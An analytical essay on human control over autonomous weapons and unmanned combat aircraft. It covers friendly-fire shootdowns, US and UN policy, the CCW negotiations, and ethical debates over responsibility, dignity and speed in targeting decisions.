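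TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship's IFF and Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been failing intermittently. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar, and the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

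These faults were most dangerous because the people on duty did not know about them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift, unaware that the IFF was malfunctioning, had taken over while the jets were returning. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were labelled "unknown". Unless an operator knows that the IFF is broken, they will take "unknown" as a sign of an enemy rather than a reason to check.

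Being able to call off an attack did not help much either. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might not have saved the first jet. The delay still matters for weapons with a human on the loop, because their supervisors may only be able to stop the next attack.

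Investigators blamed the captain more than earlier investigators had blamed the Patriot crews. According to Task & Purpose, they found that the captain had "low situational awareness", that the crew failed to restore it, and that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The difference in blame is defensible because the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed their rules and could see almost nothing that contradicted the label, whereas several pieces of information on the Gettysburg pointed to friendly aircraft. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not speak up firmly enough.

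The IFF software fault also affected other ships, and the Navy told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the accident.

On 4 December 2026, another US aircraft shot down an American F-16 in the Middle East, and the pilot ejected. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the military attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting". The case may be a closer parallel to CCA, but that phrase does not reveal whether a person or software identified the target, so the case supports no conclusion until investigators publish more.

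### The argument that supervision is already nominal

Bode and Watts, who published their study with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, argue that such accidents reflect a long decline in human control. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, including 11 short-range systems, 11 area defences and six defences against ballistic missiles, using public sources such as manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries and the press. For each system, they looked for information on its automated functions, upgrades, response speed and the number of targets it can handle at once. They then examined the Patriot accidents and the shooting down of three airliners: Iran Air 655, Malaysia Airlines 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 over Tehran in 2020.

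They call control "meaningless" in two senses. First, an operator may be unable to deliberate about a particular target because the system is too fast and complex. Second, as militaries hand over more tasks, people may come to accept a smaller human role as normal without anyone openly deciding on it. In automatic mode, several short-range systems reportedly need about six seconds from detection to firing. Russia's S-400, which has a much longer range, reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once.

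Bode and Watts set three conditions for real control, in addition to the power to abort. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and what its weaknesses are, understand the situation, and be able to critically examine the system's choice of target. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the power to stop the attack but met none of these three conditions well.

The catalogue is better evidence of what the systems can do than of how crews use them. The six-second response time applies to automatic mode, and crews may use another mode or have minutes of warning. Bode and Watts acknowledge that they could not observe the systems, that rules of engagement are mostly secret and that manufacturers may exaggerate. Speed only partly explains the accidents. The Patriot crew had a minute but lacked the information to use it well.

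Not all upgrades reduce the operator's role. One example in the catalogue is an infrared camera on the French Crotale system, which can show an operator whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

### What a set of failures can prove

The strongest reason for caution about these cases is that they can show how supervision fails, but not how often. Researchers learn of them because governments investigate the destruction of an airliner or a friendly jet, but governments seldom publish lists of correct engagements and almost never count the times an operator stopped a wrong one. Even after the invasion of Iraq, Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* noted that Central Command had not announced how many Patriot missiles its forces had fired.

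The Army later released enough figures to calculate a friendly-fire rate for Patriot in 2003. US units made 11 engagements, of which two, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. Across 41,000 sorties, those two losses amount to about one per 20,000. The rate per sortie is relevant to a pilot wondering whether it is safe to fly, but an operator about to approve a shot should consider the rate per engagement. That rate is very uncertain because there were only 11 engagements.

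An assessment of these weapons also has to include their successes. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times before the Gettysburg's mistake. Despite the criticism of automatic mode, Hawley still considers it necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together, because people could not approve each shot fast enough. Holding fire can also be deadly, as when the Stark's captain did not fire and 37 sailors died.

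Defenders of automation can fairly point out that human error contributed to most of these accidents, but that does not establish what should be fixed. The Patriot officer made an error in bringing the launchers to ready, and so did whoever designed a system in which that order could fire a missile. Replacing the officer would not correct the design error.

### From missile batteries to unmanned aircraft

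The table compares an air defence crew with two kinds of operator in an unmanned combat air system (UCAS). Its entries are inferences from these accidents and from how the aircraft work.

| | Air defence crew | Operator attacking a ground launcher | Fighter pilot commanding CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost of waiting | The crew may die | The launcher may escape or fire | The CCA, or the pilot's own fighter, may be lost |
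| Evidence that a target is friendly or civilian | IFF, flight plans, shared tracks | Mostly images and intelligence | IFF and shared tracks, which jamming may disrupt |
| Help from other people | A team in the same room or by radio | Usually a crew and intelligence staff | Often only by radio |
| Other work | Tracking many contacts | Possibly other aircraft | Flying and fighting |

In some respects, an unmanned aircraft's operator is worse off than the crew of a ship or air-defence battery. The crew defends a known place, and most of what it must not shoot carries a transponder, whereas a clinic next to a launcher the aircraft is targeting has none. An aircraft over enemy territory also depends on a data link, and the Tornado case shows the danger of a weapon's operators losing contact with people who have a fuller picture of the situation.

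The operator's great advantage is that an unmanned aircraft has nobody aboard to protect. The Patriot and Vincennes crews fired partly because they thought they were about to be attacked, and the Navy knew from the attack on the Stark that waiting could get sailors killed. A commander can order a UCAS to hold fire on a doubtful contact and accept the loss of the aircraft. That order is harder to give when a CCA is protecting a crewed fighter, because the pilot giving it may be risking their own life.

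## What laws and military policies require of human control

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and no general rule of international law requires a person to approve every shot. An unmanned combat aircraft falls under the same law of armed conflict as a crewed bomber or an artillery battery. That law requires a good deal of knowledge from the people who plan and order attacks. Governments also set their own policies on how to design such weapons and who may approve them, but can change or waive a policy much more easily than a treaty.

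### What the law requires people to find out

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain, Australia and most other states have joined it. The United States and Turkey have not, although the United States accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

*Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The missile launcher at the edge of the town is a lawful target because it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage, but the lorry of the same size that comes out from under the bridge may not be. Somebody therefore has to identify the object. Under the Protocol, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one.

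*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software might estimate how far fragments will fly and how many people are in the clinic next door. The advantage is harder for a machine to judge because it depends on the commander's plan. Destroying the launcher may matter greatly if thirty aircraft must fly past it within the hour, but hardly at all if the commander has just cancelled their mission. If the aircraft's software received the plan at take-off but not the cancellation, it would overestimate the advantage.

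*Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. An operator who can check the target with a camera before approving the attack must do so, while a crew under fire with only a radar may have to decide with less information. A commander who won't be able to call off the aircraft needs stronger grounds for the attack beforehand.

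These duties belong to people. The *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating text from the UN's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), says the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". An attack with a human out of the loop is therefore not automatically illegal, but whoever launches the aircraft has to meet the duties in advance, for targets that nobody has yet seen.

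### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the Protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts similar reviews under its own policy.

Reviewers can assess a bomb by its blast and accuracy, but for an aircraft that selects targets they also need to know how often its software misclassifies a lorry as a launcher, and under what conditions. They may find the weapon lawful over open desert but not near a town. The review then informs the commander, who has to know which conditions the reviewers accepted and whether the day's mission meets them.

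Software changes can make a legal review out of date. The X-62A's team retrained its AI daily, so a review of Monday's version would not necessarily hold for Friday's. The rolling text calls for a new review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) goes further, calling for continuous legal review of materially modified systems. It also finds that the framework from the UN talks places few direct obligations on the companies that write the software.

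Each state conducts its own reviews, and no international body checks them. The rolling text encourages states to exchange their practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrecy. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether reviewers tested an aircraft against decoys or relied only on the manufacturer's claims.

### What the US directive allows

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Exercising judgment can mean deciding how, when,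 where and why to use a weapon, without manual control over it. The directive does not promise to keep a human in the loop, though people often read it that way.

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does:

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This is the human in the loop. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target that a person chose.
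- An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon selects and engages targets itself, while a person can monitor it and halt an attack.
- An **autonomous** weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Supervised weapons are a subset of this group.

The missile shot by the YFQ-44A in July 2026 fits the first category, since an operator ordered the aircraft to engage a particular track. But this classification depends heavily on the word "selected", and an operator who accepts the software's recommendation after three seconds has still selected the target. The directive requires operator training and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, which should make such hasty approval less likely, but it does not set a minimum time for the decision or list the facts the operator must know.

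Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree to development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

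Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review unless they have a mode in which they would act as autonomous weapons. Supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided that they fire at equipment and not at people. The 2023 revision has a similar exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed drones. A CCA that automatically shot down a missile fired at it might qualify. It is more doubtful that a CCA that automatically shot down a crewed enemy fighter would qualify, because the fighter is equipment with a person inside.

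The testing rules may matter more to a commander than the review. Weapons must work in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. None of the simulator trials with pilots included such an adversary. Weapons must also complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or ask the operator before continuing. If machine learning changes the software, the weapon must be tested again.

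The 2023 version was still in force in the spring of 2026, and the defence secretary must tell Congress within 30 days of any change to it. Congress also requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and the defence act for 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the definitions should be updated because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

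Most of the reported changes in 2026 are organisational. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of an unmanned systems manager who answers directly to the department's leadership. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that guidance two months later set deadlines for it. A new command does not change the standard of human judgment, but it would probably lead to more weapons reviews and more requests to waive them.

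The Air Force has said that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon from a CCA. This rule is therefore stricter than the directive, and the service could relax it without breaking the department's policy if the aircraft passed the review.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to hold the Pentagon to a tighter limit by refusing to allow the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and when Anthropic refused to give way, it labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

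Anthropic's objection on weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove necessary for defence but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The directive also requires reliability, but it could not have settled the dispute because it lets department officials decide whether a system is reliable enough, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep that judgement in its contract.

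The dispute shows that "any lawful use" is a broad permission in a field where the law contains no specific ban. It has little bearing on the software that flies today's CCA, because Claude is a general-purpose language model and companies such as Shield AI build separate programs for piloting aircraft.

### Britain, Turkey and other states building unmanned fighters

British policy is worded more restrictively than the American directive, but the two differ less in practice than the wording suggests. The British government has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. A British commander could therefore satisfy the policy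 before take-off by choosing the area, the time and the kinds of target. Whether a weapon under such limits still counts as "fully autonomous" depends on the definition.

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Britain wanted further UN work to remain based on existing humanitarian law and to have broad support, but did not call for a treaty, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

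Turkey, whose Kızılelma is one of the most advanced unmanned fighters, set out its views at the expert group's last session that month. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said Turkey understands that the text's references to control and human judgment neither create a new legal standard nor require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. Turkey also reads the text as permitting autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand.

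If an enemy aircraft fires at a fighter such as the Kızılelma, the surest protection may be to shoot the attacker down. Turkey did not specify whether its reading of "self-protection" extends that far or covers only steps such as turning away and releasing decoys.

Russia, which is also developing a large combat drone, told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Austria, which wants a treaty, replied in effect that leaving the decision to each state would produce "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Both are right about the present position, because international law does not define how much control is enough.

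### The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, and Creutz (2026) points out in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that this allows a single great power to block a decision.

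In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, excerpted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Human involvement may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life, so a state could count careful design and testing as well as approval of an attack. In 2023, Digital Watch reports, the expert group added that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations.

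The group then received a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* describes this wording as carefully crafted. The wording let states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one work on the same document.

By December 2025 that document had a fairly concrete account of control. The GGE on LAWS text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve it:

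- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by restricting the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission limits without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can neutralise itself.
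- It operates within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The text would also prohibit using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It calls for states to test weapons realistically, train operators and take measures against automation bias. Much of this concerns awareness, mostly of the weapon. None of it requires a person to approve each attack. Every line was provisional until states had agreed on the whole text.

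The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Netherlands, which chaired the talks, announced that 128 states had reached consensus. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the report keeps a requirement for control and human judgment and explains how people exercise them.

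Others thought the report had lost too much. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The Korean news magazine 한겨레21 reports in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that phrases on human control and protection were among the text removed. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was good enough to start negotiating from.

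The final text's definition of lethal autonomous weapons may matter a great deal for unmanned fighters. On the last day, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, not what its designers meant it for. On that reading, a CCA whose software could find and attack targets on its own might count as a lethal autonomous weapon even on a mission where a pilot approves every shot.

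In den Bosch also distinguished two kinds of order. If the people planning an attack have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, the aircraft is carrying out their choice. A pilot who checks eight approaching aircraft and approves an attack on those eight tracks has given this kind of order. If the planners name a category, as in "attack any enemy fighter", and the system determines which objects belong to it, the system is selecting the targets.

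The review conference in Geneva that November had to decide what to do with the report. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. During the last night, the "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". By about two in the morning, the draft referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three.

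States at a UN arms conference eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will develop it in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

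The Swiss presidency called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes humanitarian law, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold, who favours binding rules, concludes that states will have to pursue them elsewhere. The process has arguably moved forward, because the group now has an instrument to write and a deadline, but the wording lets any state block the text from becoming law.

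The UN General Assembly is a possible alternative because it votes by majority. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025, 156 states backed a further resolution in its disarmament committee and five opposed it, including Russia and the United States. Neither resolution is binding. The Assembly could open treaty negotiations without Russian or American consent, but a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and several of the countries building unmanned fighters might not join.

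### A ten-minute patrol

Suppose a commander orders a CCA to attack any hostile aircraft inside a box 40 kilometres square for the next ten minutes. The commander has specified a category of target, and the CCA will decide which aircraft belong to it. Under the US directive, the CCA is an autonomous weapon, or an operator-supervised one if a pilot watches and can stop it. It is also a lethal autonomous weapon on In den Bosch's reading.

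The software has to infer whether an aircraft is hostile from its radar signals, shape, behaviour and failure to answer an IFF query, because sensors cannot measure hostility. The commander needs to know which of these cues the software relies on.

The commander also has to know about aircraft outside the box. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers 150 kilometres in ten minutes, so any that start within that distance of the box could reach it before the patrol ends. The area they might come from is about 96,000 square kilometres, sixty times the size of the box.

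The danger of the order depends heavily on the traffic. If civil aircraft cross the box at random, six times an hour on average, an average of one will enter per patrol. If the authorities have closed most of the airspace and only one crosses every four hours, the average falls to about 0.04. Suppose the software mistakes one civil aircraft in 100 for an enemy. It would then attack a civil aircraft about once in 100 patrols in the busy airspace and once in 2,400 in the quiet one. The aircraft, software and order are the same in both cases, so the commander can tell the cases apart only by knowing the traffic.

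The table applies each set of rules to this order. The entries are inferences, because no government has published a ruling on such a patrol.

| Rules | Would they allow the patrol? | What the commander would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, if the attacks can meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions | Which civil, medical and friendly aircraft could enter, what wreckage might fall on, and how the software recognises an enemy |
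| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, after senior review or a waiver | How the software performs against an enemy who adapts, and whether it will respect the boundary and the time limit |
| US Air Force rule for CCA | No, because an operator must decide on each release | What each target is at the moment of approval |
| British policy | Probably, if setting the limits is enough involvement in this context | What those limits would let the aircraft do in this airspace |
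| Turkey's stated position | Yes, within limits a person authorised beforehand | Whatever Turkey's existing legal obligations require |
| UN draft of December 2025, not binding | Yes, with a limit on the number of engagements | The effects to expect, and how to deactivate the aircraft in time |

The exemptions in the American directive would not help much here. They cover the defence of bases, crewed vehicles and drones, and an order to hunt for targets in an area of sky goes beyond that. The order doesn't specify the number of engagements, but this is easy to add, and the CCA's missile load limits the number in any case.

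If jamming cut the data link after four minutes, the Air Force's rule would stop the CCA from firing, because no operator could decide whether to release a weapon. The other rules could let it continue. A timer that ends the patrol might satisfy the UN draft, which allows self-deactivation, and the British limits would still apply. The directive would allow the CCA to continue if officials had approved it to operate unsupervised. Under the law of armed conflict, the answer would depend on whether the commander had good reason at the outset to expect the airspace to stay clear. An airliner could fly 90 kilometres in the remaining six minutes, and if one turned towards the box to avoid a storm, nobody could warn the CCA.

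## The argument over whether a person must decide each attack

Existing law can let a commander send an aircraft after targets nobody has yet seen, if the commander knows enough beforehand. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes the American directive as a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". Critics want a person to consider each attack. They argue that people need time to judge a target, that somebody must answer for a wrongful death, and that killing a person without human thought wrongs the victim. Supporters of letting machines decide reply that a person is too slow for air combat and cannot help once the enemy has jammed the data link.

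### Time to deliberate

The roboticist Noel Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who want limits on military robots. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) starts with the psychology of fast and slow thinking. Fast, automatic thinking works well for riding a bicycle, but it also leads people to suppress doubt, invent intentions, accept suggestions and overlook missing evidence. An observer may see people loading rakes onto a truck and conclude they are loading rifles. Slow deliberation can correct such mistakes, but stress and hurry easily disrupt it.

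Sharkey therefore grades control over attacks by how much room it leaves for deliberation:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

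Sharkey considers level 1 ideal, would accept level 2 if the operator really deliberates, and rejects the other three. Rejecting level 3 is the most surprising, because it has a human in the loop. A fighter pilot who approves a target proposed by a CCA's software would satisfy the US Air Force's rule but not Sharkey's. The evidence is Cummings's experiment with an interface for managing Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators at level 3 were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong.

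At level 4, the short time limit reinforces automation bias, and the attack goes ahead if an operator in doubt does nothing. Sharkey objects that this default reverses the legal presumption in favour of civilians. The Patriot accidents are the example given, though the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and their main problem was a lack of information.

Sharkey considers control meaningful only if the operator has "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when an attack begins. The operator must also take an active part, be able to notice changes since the planning stage, have time to weigh the target and the likely harm, and be able to stop the attack quickly.

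Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, had criticised an earlier version of these demands from Sharkey's committee. They pointed out that people have attacked without perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A standard that would also prohibit weapons this old does little to identify what is new about autonomous ones.

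They propose three conditions instead. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Operators must also know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers must test the weapon, and operators must train with it, so that operators can control it effectively.

The first two conditions concern what operators know. To show what these conditions exclude, Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, but knows nothing about the attack. They argue that a fighter pilot who fires at a distant aircraft does have meaningful control, even with only seconds to decide and only sensor data to go on, because the pilot uses the data to judge whether the attack is right.

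The catapult example is a good answer to the demand for "full" awareness. But Horowitz and Scharre derive their conditions from existing practices they consider acceptable, so the conditions are a poor test of whether an existing practice is bad. Horowitz and Scharre also don't say how anyone would establish that an operator has enough information. The crew of the Vincennes believed they had enough, and people judge their own awareness poorly, so someone else would have to check.

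Sharkey's line between levels 2 and 3 is also hard to defend. A list of one target is level 3, and adding a second target makes it level 2. Yet an operator can deliberate about a single proposal given ten minutes and independent pictures, but not about a list in five seconds. The Tomahawk experiment is a good reason to require time and independent evidence when a person approves a machine's proposal, but a weaker reason to forbid the arrangement.

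### Who answers for a wrong attack

Suppose an unmanned aircraft that learns from experience attacks a column of ambulances. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. Sandner, in *Future Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles (UCAV) And The Ethics Of Responsibility*, applies Sparrow's three candidates to unmanned combat aircraft:

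- **The programmer** may have warned that the aircraft could attack wrong targets, and cannot predict every choice of a machine that learns.
- **The commanding officer** ordered the mission, but the more the aircraft decides by itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.
- **The machine** cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense.

Sparrow finds none of the candidates for responsibility satisfactory. A just war requires that people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, so Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Sandner concludes, more practically, that a human should carry the responsibility for now, but admits that this can be unjust to someone who did not order the particular attack.

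Wing Commander Guy Edwards, who worked on future concepts at the British Ministry of Defence, replied to Sparrow in 2013. He argues in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems* that sending a robot on a mission is a commander's decision like any other. Commanders already rely on specialists, such as lawyers, for matters they do not fully understand. With equally good technical advice, they could fairly be held responsible for what a robot does.

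This works well for errors that a commander could have foreseen, but less well for those nobody could have. An officer who knows that an aircraft misidentifies one airliner in 100, and still sends it into busy airspace, has knowingly put passengers at risk. But when a bomb's fin breaks and the bomb falls on a house, people usually call it an accident and do not look for a culprit. Sparrow's problem concerns cases between these two, in which the machine's behaviour seems too much like a choice to be an accident but was too unpredictable to be the commander's fault.

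Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance. A general might do this for everything a squadron of unmanned aircraft does. That would guarantee that someone takes the blame, and it might make the general more careful about where the squadron goes. But Sparrow asks whom people can *justly* hold responsible, and volunteering for blame does not make someone guilty.

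*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that arguments like Sparrow's are flawed and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. A supporter of this view could question whether the aircraft really decides anything. If it only carries out what people built and ordered, those people share the responsibility, as they would if a bridge they had built collapsed. Working out each person's share may be difficult, but the same problem arises in accidents of that kind.

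Requiring a person to approve each attack does not remove the difficulty of assigning responsibility for mistakes. In *Nightfall*, Byrnes (2014) recalls how American fighter pilots mistakenly shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. People made every decision, yet nobody went to jail, because the failure involved several crews, their training, procedures and equipment. Investigators may be able to name an operator who approved a target after three seconds, but that operator may have had little real influence on the attack.

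*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes a test that fits this problem better and has two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The *tracing* condition requires at least one of those people to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

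The clinic next to the missile launcher gives the commander a reason to hold fire. The system meets the tracking condition if the clinic's presence would stop the attack, whether the software or the operator recognises the building. It meets the tracing condition if, say, the commander knows how often the software overlooks such buildings and accepts responsibility for deploying the system. Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, and a hasty approval might not meet either one.

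The test is much harder to apply than a rule about who authorises an attack. Engineers would have to change the morally relevant facts one at a time, such as by placing a clinic beside the launcher or having friendly troops capture it, and check that the system's behaviour changes correctly. They cannot try every fact that might matter in a war. People's reasons also conflict, since a pilot in danger may want the launcher destroyed whatever is beside it. Still, the test clarifies the purpose of approval, which helps to separate useful approvals from empty ones.

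### Dignity

Some critics would object to letting a machine decide on attacks even if it made fewer mistakes than people do and a general was prepared to answer for the rest. Peter Asaro, whom Edwards quotes, argues that in killing, "each instance is deserving of human attention and consideration". Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, members of Sharkey's committee, include the same concern among their grounds for human control. On this view, they explain in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, human dignity requires that only human beings make decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) also treats human control as an ethical need as well as a legal one.

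The objection applies to attacks on enemy fighters as well as civilians. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argues that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect. A reply with nearly the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), contends that the supposed difference between these weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

Missile combat partly supports the reply. A pilot who fires at an aircraft 50 miles away sees a symbol and never learns who was inside. If that attack shows enough respect for the person killed, it is hard to explain why a machine's attack would not. A defender of the dignity argument could answer that the pilot at least knows this particular attack will probably kill someone and chooses it anyway. This difference is real but small, because a commander who orders an aircraft to attack any enemy entering an area also knows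 that people may die there.

Edwards replies that if robots ever became moral agents, their decisions would be no less valid than a soldier's, and that if they do not, the people who use them remain fully accountable. The second point does not answer the objection, because someone can be held accountable for an attack even if nobody thought about the victim beforehand.

Edwards's evidence about how people treat one another in war is more troubling for the critics. In a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Aircrew might answer differently from these ground troops, but having a person decide each attack does not guarantee that the decision will respect the people it affects.

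The dignity argument does not depend on how good the technology is, so better sensors cannot refute it. But it also requires human decisions even when machines would kill fewer civilians. If people killed ten civilians by mistake where a machine would have killed five, anyone who insisted on human decisions would have to justify the five extra deaths to the victims' families. Critics of autonomous weapons can fairly answer that nobody has shown such an advantage in real combat. If somebody did, dignity alone would be a weak reason to give up that advantage.

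### Speed and broken links

Byrnes, then a captain in the US Air Force, made the boldest case for machine authority in air combat. In his paper *Nightfall*, he imagines the FQ-X, a small, stealthy unmanned fighter that closes to gun range and fires a shell into a vital part of an enemy aircraft's engine. People take 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to something simple, and in that time a computer can make millions of corrections. Byrnes concludes that a human pilot could never win a direct contest with such a machine. The AlphaDogfight Trials supported this six years later, though only with perfect information.

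Edwards also points to the delay in the data link, commonly one to five seconds for remotely operated aircraft. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers one to five kilometres in that time, so an aircraft that needed a distant operator's approval to dodge would often be hit before the approval arrived.

These are excellent reasons to let software fly, dodge and aim, but weaker reasons to let it choose whom to attack. When two fighters are closing at 600 metres a second, the gap between them shrinks by 150 metres during a quarter-second delay in reacting and by 12 kilometres during a 20-second review. The review is a serious burden, but an operator can often do it before the fast part of the fight begins.

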